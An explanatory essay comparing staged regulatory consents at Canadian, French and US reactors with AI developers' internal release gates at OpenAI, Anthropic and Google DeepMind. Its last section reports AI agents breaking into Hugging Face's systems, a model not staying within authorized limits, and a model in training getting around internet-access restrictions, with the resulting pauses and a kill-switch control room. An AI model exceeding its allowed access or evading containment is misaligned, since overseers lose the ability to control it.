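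At Unit 2, CNSC staff finished their assessment before the operator made its request. According to the references in *CNSC authorizes removal of Regulatory Hold Point 4 for Darlington Unit 2* (Jammal, 2020), staff dated their assessment for the 35 percent hold 7 May 2020, Ontario Power Generation sent its formal request on 11 May, and the CNSC gave consent on 13 May. The order was the same at the other three holds (Jammal, 2019, *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 1*; Jammal, 2020, *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 2*; Jammal, 2020, *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 3*).

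| Hold | Staff assessment | Formal request | Second staff memo | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading fuel | 21 October 2019 | 4 November | 5 November | 5 November |
| Leaving guaranteed shutdown | 26 March 2020 | 3 April | 5 April | 5 April |
| Exceeding 1 percent | 28 April 2020 | 29 April | 2 May | 2 May |
| Exceeding 35 percent | 7 May 2020 | 11 May | 13 May | 13 May |

In the process that CNSC described in 2019, staff reviewed the work itself and received evidence as the operator completed each item. The formal request came at the end of the review, so the two days between request and consent are almost no guide to how long staff spent on it.

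The order doesn't show that consent was certain on 7 May. Staff wrote a second memo at each hold, dated the same day as the consent, and Jammal relied on both documents. This second memo probably confirmed that the operator had closed the last open items, although the letters do not describe its contents.

The dates also do not show that the review was thorough. Staff could have produced an assessment dated 7 May whether they spent six months on the evidence or skimmed it. To judge how thorough they were, a reader would need the assessment itself, and preferably the questions staff asked the operator before writing it.

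For Units 1 and 4 the request came first. In at least six of the eight cases, staff dated their assessment the same day as the consent, so the dates show no sign of the seven working days planned in 2019. Staff may have given the official their recommendation earlier and finished the supporting document later. If not, he had at most a few hours to read the assessment before signing.

Bruce, which a different company operates, is an even clearer example of the point about turnaround times. Bruce Power asked on 30 January 2026 for Unit 3 to leave guaranteed shutdown, and Jammal (2026), in *CNSC letter to Bruce Power regarding regulatory hold point 2*, consented on 6 May, 96 days later. Bruce Power did not yet have permission to load fuel when it asked. CNSC's *Status Report on Power Reactors* (2026) records that staff released that earlier hold only on 16 February. The 96 days therefore don't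 show that the review was much slower than at Darlington.

Bruce Power's later requests came just as early. It asked to exceed 1 percent power on 12 February and 35 percent on 16 March. *CNSC letter to Bruce Power regarding regulatory hold point 3* (Jammal, 2026) gave the first consent on 21 May, after 98 days, and *CNSC letter to Bruce Power regarding regulatory hold point 4* (Jammal, 2026) gave the second on 2 June, after 78 days. The reactor started in May, so its low-power test results did not exist when Bruce Power sent the March request. For Unit 6 in 2023, Bruce Power requested both consents in one letter on 22 June and received them on 1 and 9 September. These intervals mainly reflect how early Bruce Power sends its requests.

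### Consent with conditions

All 24 holds on the six reactors that have completed this process at the two stations ended in consent. At least four of the consents involved an extra requirement or an unfinished problem, and these four are the best evidence of what the reviews did.

- **Unit 2, leaving guaranteed shutdown.** Some of the instruments measuring flow in the emergency cooling system, which floods the core if normal cooling fails, gave inaccurate readings. Jammal let the reactor leave its shutdown state on condition that the operator repaired them before the main cooling system reached 90°C. Otherwise the reactor had to go back into guaranteed shutdown.

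- **Unit 3, exceeding 35 percent.** Crews had fitted the wrong flow-restricting parts to the pipes feeding two fuel channels. Jammal (2023), in *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 4*, accepted the operator's evidence that the reactor could still run safely at full power. The first set of precautions covered 80 days of full-power running, while the operator studied a longer-term solution. If it missed the deadline for the follow-up work, it would need the Commission's approval to continue operating.

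- **Unit 1, exceeding 35 percent.** CNSC staff required closer oversight of the restart and of the unit's readiness. Jammal, in *Darlington NGS*, consented after staff were satisfied that the operator had put the extra measures in place.

- **Unit 4, exceeding 1 percent.** The operator had postponed many items it was supposed to finish before this hold. CNSC's *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 3* (2026) contains a "special condition" about them, discussed below.

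In the first three cases the regulator made its request when the operator most wanted its consent. An NRC inspector could find the same faults, but would have to persuade the operator or the agency to act on them while the reactor kept running. A hold is simpler for the regulator, which does not have to prove a violation because the operator has to show that it is ready.

The condition at Unit 3 was particularly well designed because it had a deadline and a consequence, and it took the decision away from the official who had granted the exception. The restart also shows that faults can get past a hold. The reactor had already passed three holds with the wrong parts, which had presumably been in place since the rebuild. Checks of the water flow through the channels revealed the problem before the reactor went above 35 percent, so the staged restart worked.

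The condition at Unit 4 is weaker. The operator asked for consent on 12 February 2026 and sent three emails about postponed items on 12, 14 and 15 February, two of them with "bulk" in the subject line. It received consent on 16 February. Staff concluded that the delays did not appreciably increase the risk, and they may well have been right, since many of the items could have been minor. But the letter also contains the standard statement that the operator had met all prerequisites for the hold.

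Many of the items were moved to dates after the 35 percent hold, the last one. For these, the letter contains only requests that the operator tell staff as the work is completed and give firm dates for anything left until after the refurbishment. If a date slipped, the regulator had no later consent to withhold. It could still enforce the licence in other ways, but these take more effort than not signing a letter. A better rule would let staff move an item past the final hold only with a fixed deadline and a stated consequence for missing it, as at Unit 3.

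### France: two consents on the way to full power

Flamanville 3, in Normandy, is the first EPR reactor in France. Construction began in December 2007, and its operator, the French utility EDF, originally expected commercial operation in 2013, according to World Nuclear News' *Flamanville EPR reaches full power*. The regulator authorized commissioning in May 2024 and separately authorized the first chain reaction, which took place that September. The licence required two further consents as power rose, at 25 and 80 percent.

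According to ASNR's *Flamanville EPR* (2025), a bulletin from the French nuclear safety authority, EDF applied for consent at the 25 percent hold point on 21 January 2025, added information on 29 January and received consent on 31 January. The formal decision, ASNR (2025), instead cites an EDF letter of 28 January as the application. The wait was therefore ten days from the first application, three from the letter or two from the added information. As in Canada, the regulator had started work long before, inspecting the reactor several times in the preceding months and analysing the safety events EDF had reported.

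Before raising power, EDF had to satisfy the French authority that the system for monitoring and protecting the core was available and that the physics test results matched the design. An NRC inspector reviews the same kinds of results at 25 percent power.

The licence rule quoted in ASNR's *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2025-076625* (2025) required EDF to get consent before exceeding 80 percent power. It made an exception for normal fluctuations caused by tests at that level, so a test that briefly pushed power to 81 percent would not break the licence. The regulator gave its consent on 12 December 2025, after finding EDF's evidence "satisfactory", and the reactor reached full power two days later.

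EDF received consent on 31 January to go past 25 percent power, but probably did not use it until April, when the reactor had come back online. ASNR's annual report for 2025 dates the first step to April, but its wording refers to the "increase in power" past 25 percent, not to its authorization. Nuclear Engineering International's *Flamanville EPR hits full power* reports that EDF took the reactor offline in February for checks. In December, the authorization and the power increase were so close together that there was no such discrepancy.

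If that is right, the evidence for the 25 percent step was at least two months old by the time EDF acted on it, and the plant had been shut down in between. The French authority inspected the reactor throughout, so this may not have mattered. In general, though, regulators should specify in a consent how long it lasts and which events cancel it. Otherwise an operator could repair or alter the plant and then raise power under a consent based on its earlier condition.

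The regulator judged that EDF had conducted the startup tests well. It also reported fewer safety events in 2025 than in 2024, but still many compared with plants in normal operation. Most involved staff breaking the operating rules, and inspectors found organizational weaknesses in areas such as incident management. The regulator still gave its consent at 80 percent. Regulators may therefore learn less about staff conduct from a hold based mainly on how the reactor behaves.

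| | United States, ordinary startup | Canada, refurbished reactors | France, Flamanville 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power levels that need the regulator's consent | None | 1 and 35 percent | 25 and 80 percent |
| Consents before that | Finding before fuel loading, at plants with a combined licence | Fuel loading; leaving guaranteed shutdown | Commissioning; first chain reaction |
| Who decides that a plateau's results are good enough | The operator | One official, advised by staff | The safety authority |
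| If the regulator does nothing | The reactor may go up | The reactor waits | The reactor waits |

### How often regulators refuse

The Canadian and French regulators refused none of the requests described here. The published record isn't enough to tell whether they approve whatever they receive or operators prepare so well that there is nothing to refuse, because both countries' processes make a formal refusal unlikely even if the review is strict.

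In Canada, an operator requests consent to pass a hold point when it believes it has met the prerequisites, and by then the regulator's staff have spent months checking them. If staff find a problem, they can tell the operator, and a sensible operator will fix it before submitting the request. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show whether the review is strict. If an operator did withdraw a request and submit a new one, the consent letter might mention only the second.

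Delays leave a little more evidence. CNSC's *Status Report on Power Reactors* (2024) forecast that Unit 1's 35 percent hold would end on 3 November 2024. The operator did not request its release until 11 November, and the staff assessment followed three days later. This was also the hold at which staff demanded closer oversight of the restart. Staff may have informally told the operator not to ask yet, or the operator's own testing may have run late, but outsiders can't tell which.

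The same report forecast, about ten months ahead, that the operator would ask to load fuel into Unit 4 on 20 August 2025. The operator asked on 22 August. Missing the date by only two days suggests that the project was well prepared and that by then neither side expected a surprise. That isn't necessarily bad, since a regulator that surprises an operator at the last hold has usually missed something earlier.

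The inspections, the conditions at Units 1, 2 and 3, and the thousands of days of staff work are evidence that the Canadian review was substantive. However, the bulk deferrals at Unit 4 show that the list of prerequisites could shrink at the last minute, and a regulator that can shorten the list has less need to refuse. Good preparation still seems the better explanation for the lack of refusals at Darlington, but the evidence doesn't show how staff would have responded if the operator had insisted on going ahead with a serious fault.

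In the United States, the operator doesn't ask for the NRC's consent at ordinary plateaus, so the question hardly arises. The nearest equivalent would be how often inspectors found one of the five checks incomplete, and whether the operator had already raised power.

A regulator could make its record easier to judge with little extra work. With each consent, it could publish the date the operator first proposed to pass the hold, the problems staff found before the formal request, and every prerequisite that moved to a later stage. Readers could then see refusals that never became formal. The Unit 4 letter already does part of this, since it made public that a large number of items had moved.

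## How independent nuclear regulators are

A Canadian or French regulator can delay a reactor by declining to sign a letter. This power is weak if a minister can replace the person who declines. Many countries with nuclear plants have laws meant to prevent such replacements, but some of those laws have failed when a government badly wanted a reactor to run.

### Protections in law

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards for its member states, requires governments to ensure that a regulator is "effectively independent in its safety related decision making" and functionally separate from organizations whose interests could unduly influence it. The regulator must also have enough staff and money, freedom from political and economic pressure, and access to the highest levels of government. A country that ignores these requirements, which were revised in 2016,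 faces no penalty. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty, obliges its members to separate regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, but it also lacks penalties and relies on criticism from other members.

When separate bodies build and regulate reactors, nobody has to decide whether to stop their own reactors. Fixed terms, with removal only for misconduct or neglect, let commissioners make unpopular decisions without being fired for them. This protection is weaker for commissioners who want a second term.

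A regulator also needs its own engineers to check the operator's calculations, and money that a hostile ministry can't cut. The NRC charges applicants by the hour and collects annual fees from plants, although Congress still sets its total budget. Published decisions, such as the Canadian consent letters, make interference harder to hide because an official who gives way to a minister has to sign the published decision.

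### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged civil nuclear power and licensed it. By the early 1970s outside scientists, and some of the commission's own staff, doubted that it had been strict enough about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in January 1975, and the development work went to a new agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC's five commissioners got five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

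Four years later, after the accident at Three Mile Island, President Carter's commission of inquiry, under the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that the NRC still sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. Moving people to a new agency had not changed their habits. The inquiry also recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with one administrator whom the president could dismiss, because it thought five people sharing responsibility managed the agency badly. Carter kept the five and gave their chairman more power. So the argument that a nuclear regulator should answer to the president didn't begin with people who wanted faster licensing.

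### A regulator inside the ministry

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, created in 2001, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactor cores melted.

The Japanese parliament appointed its own inquiry into the Fukushima accident, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician. In 2012 the inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. The safety agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cause a total loss of power, but the agency had not ordered the company to act. The inquiry also found that in the 1990s regulators had asked operators to help write the justification for not preparing for a long power failure.

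That request came from the Nuclear Safety Commission, a body outside the ministry whose job included checking the ministry's work. The commission had the separation that the safety agency lacked, but it still relied on the operators for the reasoning behind a rule that applied to them. Moving the safety agency out of the ministry would not have been enough to make it independent of the operators.

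Japan replaced both bodies in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five members with parliament's consent, and the law restricts its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. Reactors had to meet new standards before they could restart, and the first did so in August 2015. In November 2024 the authority formally refused a restart for the first time, at Tsuruga Unit 2, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. The government was trying to bring more reactors back at the time, so the refusal is better evidence of independence than the authority's founding law.

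### The dismissal over Chalk River

In November 2007 Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a state-owned company, shut down its research reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, for maintenance. Staff of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) found that the company had not connected two cooling pumps to an emergency power supply that could survive an earthquake, although its licence required it to, and the reactor stayed shut. The reactor made a large share of the world's supply of an isotope used in scans for cancer and heart disease, and within weeks hospitals were postponing tests.

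The Canadian government directed the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) to take account of patients who depend on medical isotopes. In December 2007 Parliament passed an emergency law that let the reactor run for 120 days without meeting a condition of its licence, and the reactor restarted within days. On 15 January 2008 the government dismissed Linda Keen as president of the CNSC, the night before she was due to appear before a parliamentary committee. Gary Lunn, the natural resources minister, blamed her for poor leadership during the isotope shortage. Both the CNSC and the company that ran the reactor reported to Parliament through him.

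Keen challenged her removal in court and lost in 2009. The law protected commission members from removal without cause, but the judge held that the president served in that post at the government's pleasure. Keen therefore kept her seat on the commission but lost the job of running its staff. The official who signs the consents at Darlington works under the president, so the threat of dismissing the president can also affect decisions at the hold points.

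Parliament was entitled to decide that the danger to patients was greater than the danger from the pumps, and it did so in public and for a fixed period. The effect of dismissing Keen had no such limit, because every later president knew she had been dismissed after holding an operator to its licence. Outsiders cannot measure that effect, because a president who had become more cautious about refusing would leave the same records as one who found nothing to refuse.

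### The NRC since May 2025

On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reorganize in consultation with his cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Federal Register, 2025). The agency was to cut staff overall but could add people to license new reactors. He also told it to shrink its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, to the legal minimum and limit the panel's licensing reviews to "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. The NRC's mission would include "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". Congress had moved in this direction in 2024, when it told the agency not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. Still, the order gives the regulator back part of the job of promoting nuclear power, which Congress took away in 1974.

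Three weeks later, on 13 June, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman. Hanson's term ran through 2029, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports that he was the first commissioner a president had fired since the agency opened. Hanson said that Trump had given no cause. *President Trump Fires Democrat Nuclear Safety Commissioner* (Siegel and Tamborrino, 2025) quotes a White House spokesperson's explanation that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

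Edwin Lyman, a critic of the industry, called the firing an attack on the agency's independence in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Fires Nuclear Regulatory Commissioner, Undermining Public Safety* (2025). The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that wants more reactors, also objected, saying that arbitrary removals create uncertainty and threaten to delay the expansion of nuclear power. A company that expects to run a reactor for 60 years needs a licence that later presidents' appointees will also respect.

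In 2026 the Supreme Court ended most of the remaining legal protection against dismissal. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June, it ruled six to three that Trump could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) quotes the holding, which leaves an exception only for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". The NRC issues licences and punishes violations, so it is unlikely to qualify.

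*Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent included the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence. It also quotes Harvard lawyer Ari Peskoe, who pointed out that the ruling does not explicitly end the protections at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees energy markets. The same is presumably true of the NRC until a court hears a case about it, though a commissioner could not count on winning.

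Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the president must be able to remove officials who use presidential power, because otherwise they aren't accountable to him and he isn't accountable to the people for what they do. This accountability works best when voters can see the results of a decision before the next election. A weak decision about a reactor may do no visible harm for 20 years, and by then voters can't punish the president who wanted it.

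### Test reactors without an NRC licence

Alongside the first order, Trump issued a second telling the Department of Energy to approve at least three test reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of each reaching first criticality by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary. The department chose 11 projects from ten companies in August 2025, and the companies pay their own costs, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026). A successor programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, extends the scheme to more applicants.

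Five company reactors had started under the two programmes by late November 2026. The first four were Antares's Mark-0 on 4 June, Valar's Ward 250 on 18 June, Deployable Energy's Unity on 30 June and Aalo's test reactor on 4 July (POWER, *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*, 2026). Ward 250 is at a state energy laboratory in Utah and the other three are at Idaho National Laboratory. Oklo's Groves-1 followed in Texas in August and was the first on private land (Patel, *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*, 2026). Los Alamos National Laboratory and Westinghouse also ran criticality tests at a federal site in Nevada, outside the two programmes.

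Under the Department of Energy's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025), the department's Office of Nuclear Energy, whose purpose is to develop nuclear technology, gives most of the consents.

| Step | Who prepares it | Who consents |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on which safety rules apply | Company and department negotiate | Office of Nuclear Energy |
| Preliminary and final safety analyses | Company | Office of Nuclear Energy |
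| Startup, including fuel loading | Company prepares the plant; department staff review its readiness | Energy Secretary |
| Hold points during testing | Company proposes the points and the level of approval for each | Whoever the startup plan names, once the Office of Nuclear Energy has approved the plan |
| Tests between hold points | Company | A joint test group of company staff and a department representative |

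The department can delegate these powers. At Aalo, Energy Secretary Chris Wright himself signed the approval to load fuel, and the company had begun loading by 2 July, two days before the deadline. At Groves-1, the department authorized startup in July after a readiness review, according to World Nuclear News' *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor* (2026). Oklo (2026) announced in November that the department had cleared the last hold point, allowing unrestricted operation.

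Unlike ordinary American power reactors, these reactors have hold points during testing that need a government official's consent. But that official works for the Energy Secretary, who had a deadline from the president and said after Aalo's startup that the department had "surpassed that ask and delivered four". According to *Nuclear Energy Launch Pad* (Gehin, 2026), a set of slides for applicants, the department's Idaho office regulates the reactors, approves the projects and manages the agreements with the companies. The Office of Nuclear Energy oversees a "concierge team" that removes barriers for developers. Congress separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion in 1974.

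The same slides list rules the department has relaxed. It dropped the principle of keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, removed education and experience requirements from its order on qualifying staff, and cut the readiness review to a single three-week review. Some of these changes may be harmless at a reactor that makes almost no heat.

The slides also contain the best evidence that the department's reviewers do not approve everything they receive. An official from the Idaho office told applicants that vendors had sent "significantly deficient" safety documents, some apparently produced with AI and not checked by experts, and that many vendors had not understood the requirements they had agreed to. The official also said that requests to shorten the standard 45-day review would rarely succeed. Despite the deadline, only four of the 11 projects chosen in August 2025 had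 started by late November 2026.

The department argues that the Atomic Energy Act lets it authorize reactors for research, development and demonstration. According to POWER, the department used to do this at national laboratories, while the NRC licensed commercial reactors and demonstrations meant to show that a design was ready for the market. The pilot programme extends the department's authorization to reactors on privately controlled sites. The president's order relies on a provision for reactors "under contract with and for the account of" the department, wording that fits poorly with a reactor that a company pays for and hopes to turn into a product.

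Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* argues for the programme. Earlier nuclear projects, such as Vogtle, often went straight from paper to a full commercial plant, so their builders found mistakes when they were most expensive to fix. Building a small prototype first lets them find mistakes sooner. This is a good argument for test reactors and for raising power in stages, but it doesn't show that the department promoting the reactors should license them, since the NRC could license prototypes too if it had a workable process. Defenders of the programme would reply that it had no such process, and that the first reactor started less than ten months after the department chose its projects.

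The American Nuclear Society's *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025) reports a more cautious welcome from one group, which warned against conflicting standards and wanted the NRC to "remain fully engaged" in approving designs. But Trump's order on the NRC requires the agency to create a fast route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department has tested, and bars it from revisiting risks that either department has already addressed. A company could then use the Energy Department's judgment to get a commercial licence, and far more people would depend on that judgment.

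The stakes so far have been low, because most of the five startups were tests at close to zero power, which produce few fission products. The stakes will be higher for Kaleidos, which Radiant plans to run for the equivalent of 60 days at full power. In October 2026 the department approved the reactor's safety analysis, the first in the programme to cover full-power operation. Radiant was in the middle of its readiness review in November.

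### Who answers for delay

Regulators must answer to the legislature and the press if a reactor they licensed leaks, but if a safe reactor opens four years late or never opens, nobody can identify the people harmed by smoke from the coal plant that ran instead. Regulators therefore have a reason to ask one more question even when the answer is unlikely to matter. Chalk River was unusual because the patients waiting for its medical isotopes could complain.

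Trump's order on the NRC rests on this complaint. It contrasts the 133 completed reactors authorized between 1954 and 1978 with the two authorized since then that have entered commercial operation. But American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s as growth in demand slowed and costs rose, which weakens the comparison. According to the order, the NRC's hourly fees also reward long reviews. The fees go toward repaying a budget that Congress sets, so the agency doesn't profit from a slow review. A fairer criticism is that it has little to lose from one.

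The order gives the NRC 18 months to decide whether to approve a new reactor and one year to decide whether to extend an old one's operation. The clock may stop only if the applicant is at fault. The NRC enforces the deadlines on itself by capping the hourly fees it can recover. If it misses a deadline, the application is not automatically approved, so the applicant still has to wait, but the agency stops getting paid by that applicant.

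Suppose the fee cap covers 30,000 hours of review. In month 15, after 29,000 hours, an engineer notices that the company's cooling model doesn't match one of its experiments. Checking the mismatch would take 4,000 hours, but the NRC can recover the cost of only 1,000. Other licensees or taxpayers would have to pay for the rest. Her manager may well approve the work anyway, but he will ask whether the mismatch really matters. He will ask this more often near the end of a review, when the staff know the design best.

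Requiring a regulator to reply by a deadline would do less damage than requiring it to decide by one. The Energy Department's reviewers, for example, have 45 days to either approve a safety document or send significant comments. The NRC could adopt the same rule for each stage of a review and publish how many days the application spent with the agency and with the applicant, so that Congress could see who caused the delay. If a government still can't accept the wait, it can ask the legislature to overrule the regulator openly and for a limited time, as Canada's government did in December 2007. It can do this without removing the regulator from office.

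## Who decides on AI training and release steps today

In the United States and the European Union, a company can train or release a more capable AI model without a regulator's approval. Its managers decide, under safety policies the company wrote itself. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, people or committees review test results before a release.

Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises extra precautions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, finds them in nine developers' policies. Capability thresholds are harder to use as checkpoints than drug doses because a trial sponsor knows the next cohort's dose in advance, while an AI developer chooses how much computing power to spend on training but learns what the model can do only by testing it. The developer may therefore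 greatly increase a model's abilities before it knows it has done so.

### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model could create an unprecedented kind of threat. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

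A release decision has five steps.

1. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals.

2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It may ask for deeper study first, including tests by outsiders.

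3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the protections and the remaining risk.

4. The group recommends release, more testing of the safeguards, or stronger safeguards.

5. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the decision.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The arrangement closely resembles a plant operations review committee but has no equivalent of Constellation's 24-hour rule for disagreements. In its framework, OpenAI commits only to documenting the group's recommendation and reasoning and letting employees ask for a summary.

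The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports from the chief executive and reverse his decisions. Under terms the company agreed with Delaware's attorney general when it reorganized in October 2025, the committee can require safety measures up to halting a release. No data monitoring committee has that much power over a trial's sponsor. But a release doesn't have to wait for the committee. It goes ahead unless the directors step in, and they depend largely on the company's managers to tell them when they should.

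The framework applies to every leading model that OpenAI plans to release and to some systems it uses only internally. It is weakest at the earliest steps. For a model still in training, OpenAI chooses a version to review if its own forecasts suggest a severe risk. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. It must then say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk.

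Two later documents add to these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets California's and the EU's requirements. Unlike the older framework, it depends on legal thresholds of computing power, and the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review before each stage, from research through internal use to public release. Staff may take the results to the Safety Advisory Group, but requiring them to do so would be better, since those with the most doubtful results may be the least inclined to consult it.

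### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main gatekeeper is its Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee who oversees the company's safety policy. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, took the post in October 2024. Under the policy in force from that month until February 2026, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model could go ahead, after reading reports on its abilities and safeguards. Before acting on a decision to proceed, they had to send it and the reports to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

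The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's board, and they hold no shares, so they don't profit from a release. They can't veto a particular model, however, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular risk reports and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is defensible, because a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the new condition depends on how fast Anthropic's rivals are moving, so a reviewer's finding that the safeguards were inadequate would no longer be enough to require a pause.

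Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a warning level, staff write a response plan for approval by one or more corporate bodies, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or a Google council for trust and safety compliance. Approval is a stronger power than the advice OpenAI's group gives, at least on paper. The framework doesn't explain who appoints the councils' members, what happens if two councils disagree, or whether Google's chief executive can overrule them, so an outsider can't tell how strong a check the approval is.

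### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

OpenAI had to use its internal gates repeatedly in 2026. In July, agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that act on their own, for example by running programs.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down a service used for training, then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
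| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a coming model, Astra |
| 28 August | Restarted its large reinforcement learning run |
| 1 September | Classed Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September onwards | Halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days |
| 28 September | The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

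**The training pause.** The July incident made OpenAI doubt that its systems for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, could contain the models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company used the two weeks to isolate those systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen its training against misbehaviour. It held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra beyond the two weeks. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, and kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

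OpenAI set those requirements and judged that it had met them. The account doesn't name the person who approved the restart, and it mentions no recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, review by the board committee or outside approval.

The pause also slowed OpenAI less than it might seem. After the August restrictions, the share of computing chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by about 59 percent in a week, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The share for other models rose by about 17 percent, which offset most of the drop. Those models may well have been safer to work on, so the shift wasn't evasion. But a developer can lose less by pausing one model than an operator loses by holding a reactor at half power, and the pause need not slow AI development overall.

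OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra's Critical classification on the night of 6 August and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted on a suspicion before it had proof, as a good reviewer of a dose-escalation trial would after an ambiguous result.

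Later events are less reassuring. Under its 2025 framework, if a model reached Critical cyber ability, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, it announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release.

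So the formal classification, which would have triggered the halt, came when OpenAI considered the safeguards finished. The large training run had restarted four days earlier. OpenAI had strengthened its controls in the meantime, and the delay may have achieved much of what a halt would have. But nobody outside OpenAI could check Astra against a Critical standard published in advance. A Canadian reactor operator, by contrast, knows the prerequisites for each hold before it asks for consent.

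Two days after the classification, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people doing defensive work. This is a sensible way to escalate because a few known users can reveal problems before millions of unknown users get access. OpenAI chose the testers and will decide when to widen the group.

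According to the *Journal*, GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI's November account of its safety practices also records that the company held the model back. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's internal review can stop a release, because the company gave up a planned product that it could have released with a warning. But outsiders can learn less from this decision than from any other, since they can't see how bad the results were or whether slightly better ones would have passed.

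The 11-day halt in September began after a model in training got around restrictions on its internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report of OpenAI's November post, describes a "control room" that OpenAI has since built to intervene faster. It can cut off a research job's further model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. At present, the people who can give that order work for OpenAI. Any body that authorizes each step needs a tool like this, because refusing permission has no effect if the model keeps running.

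### Testing by invitation

Outsiders review these models by agreement with the developers. The most prominent reviewers are METR and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Both government bodies test some models before release, but neither can stop a release, and a developer can legally decline to hand over its model.

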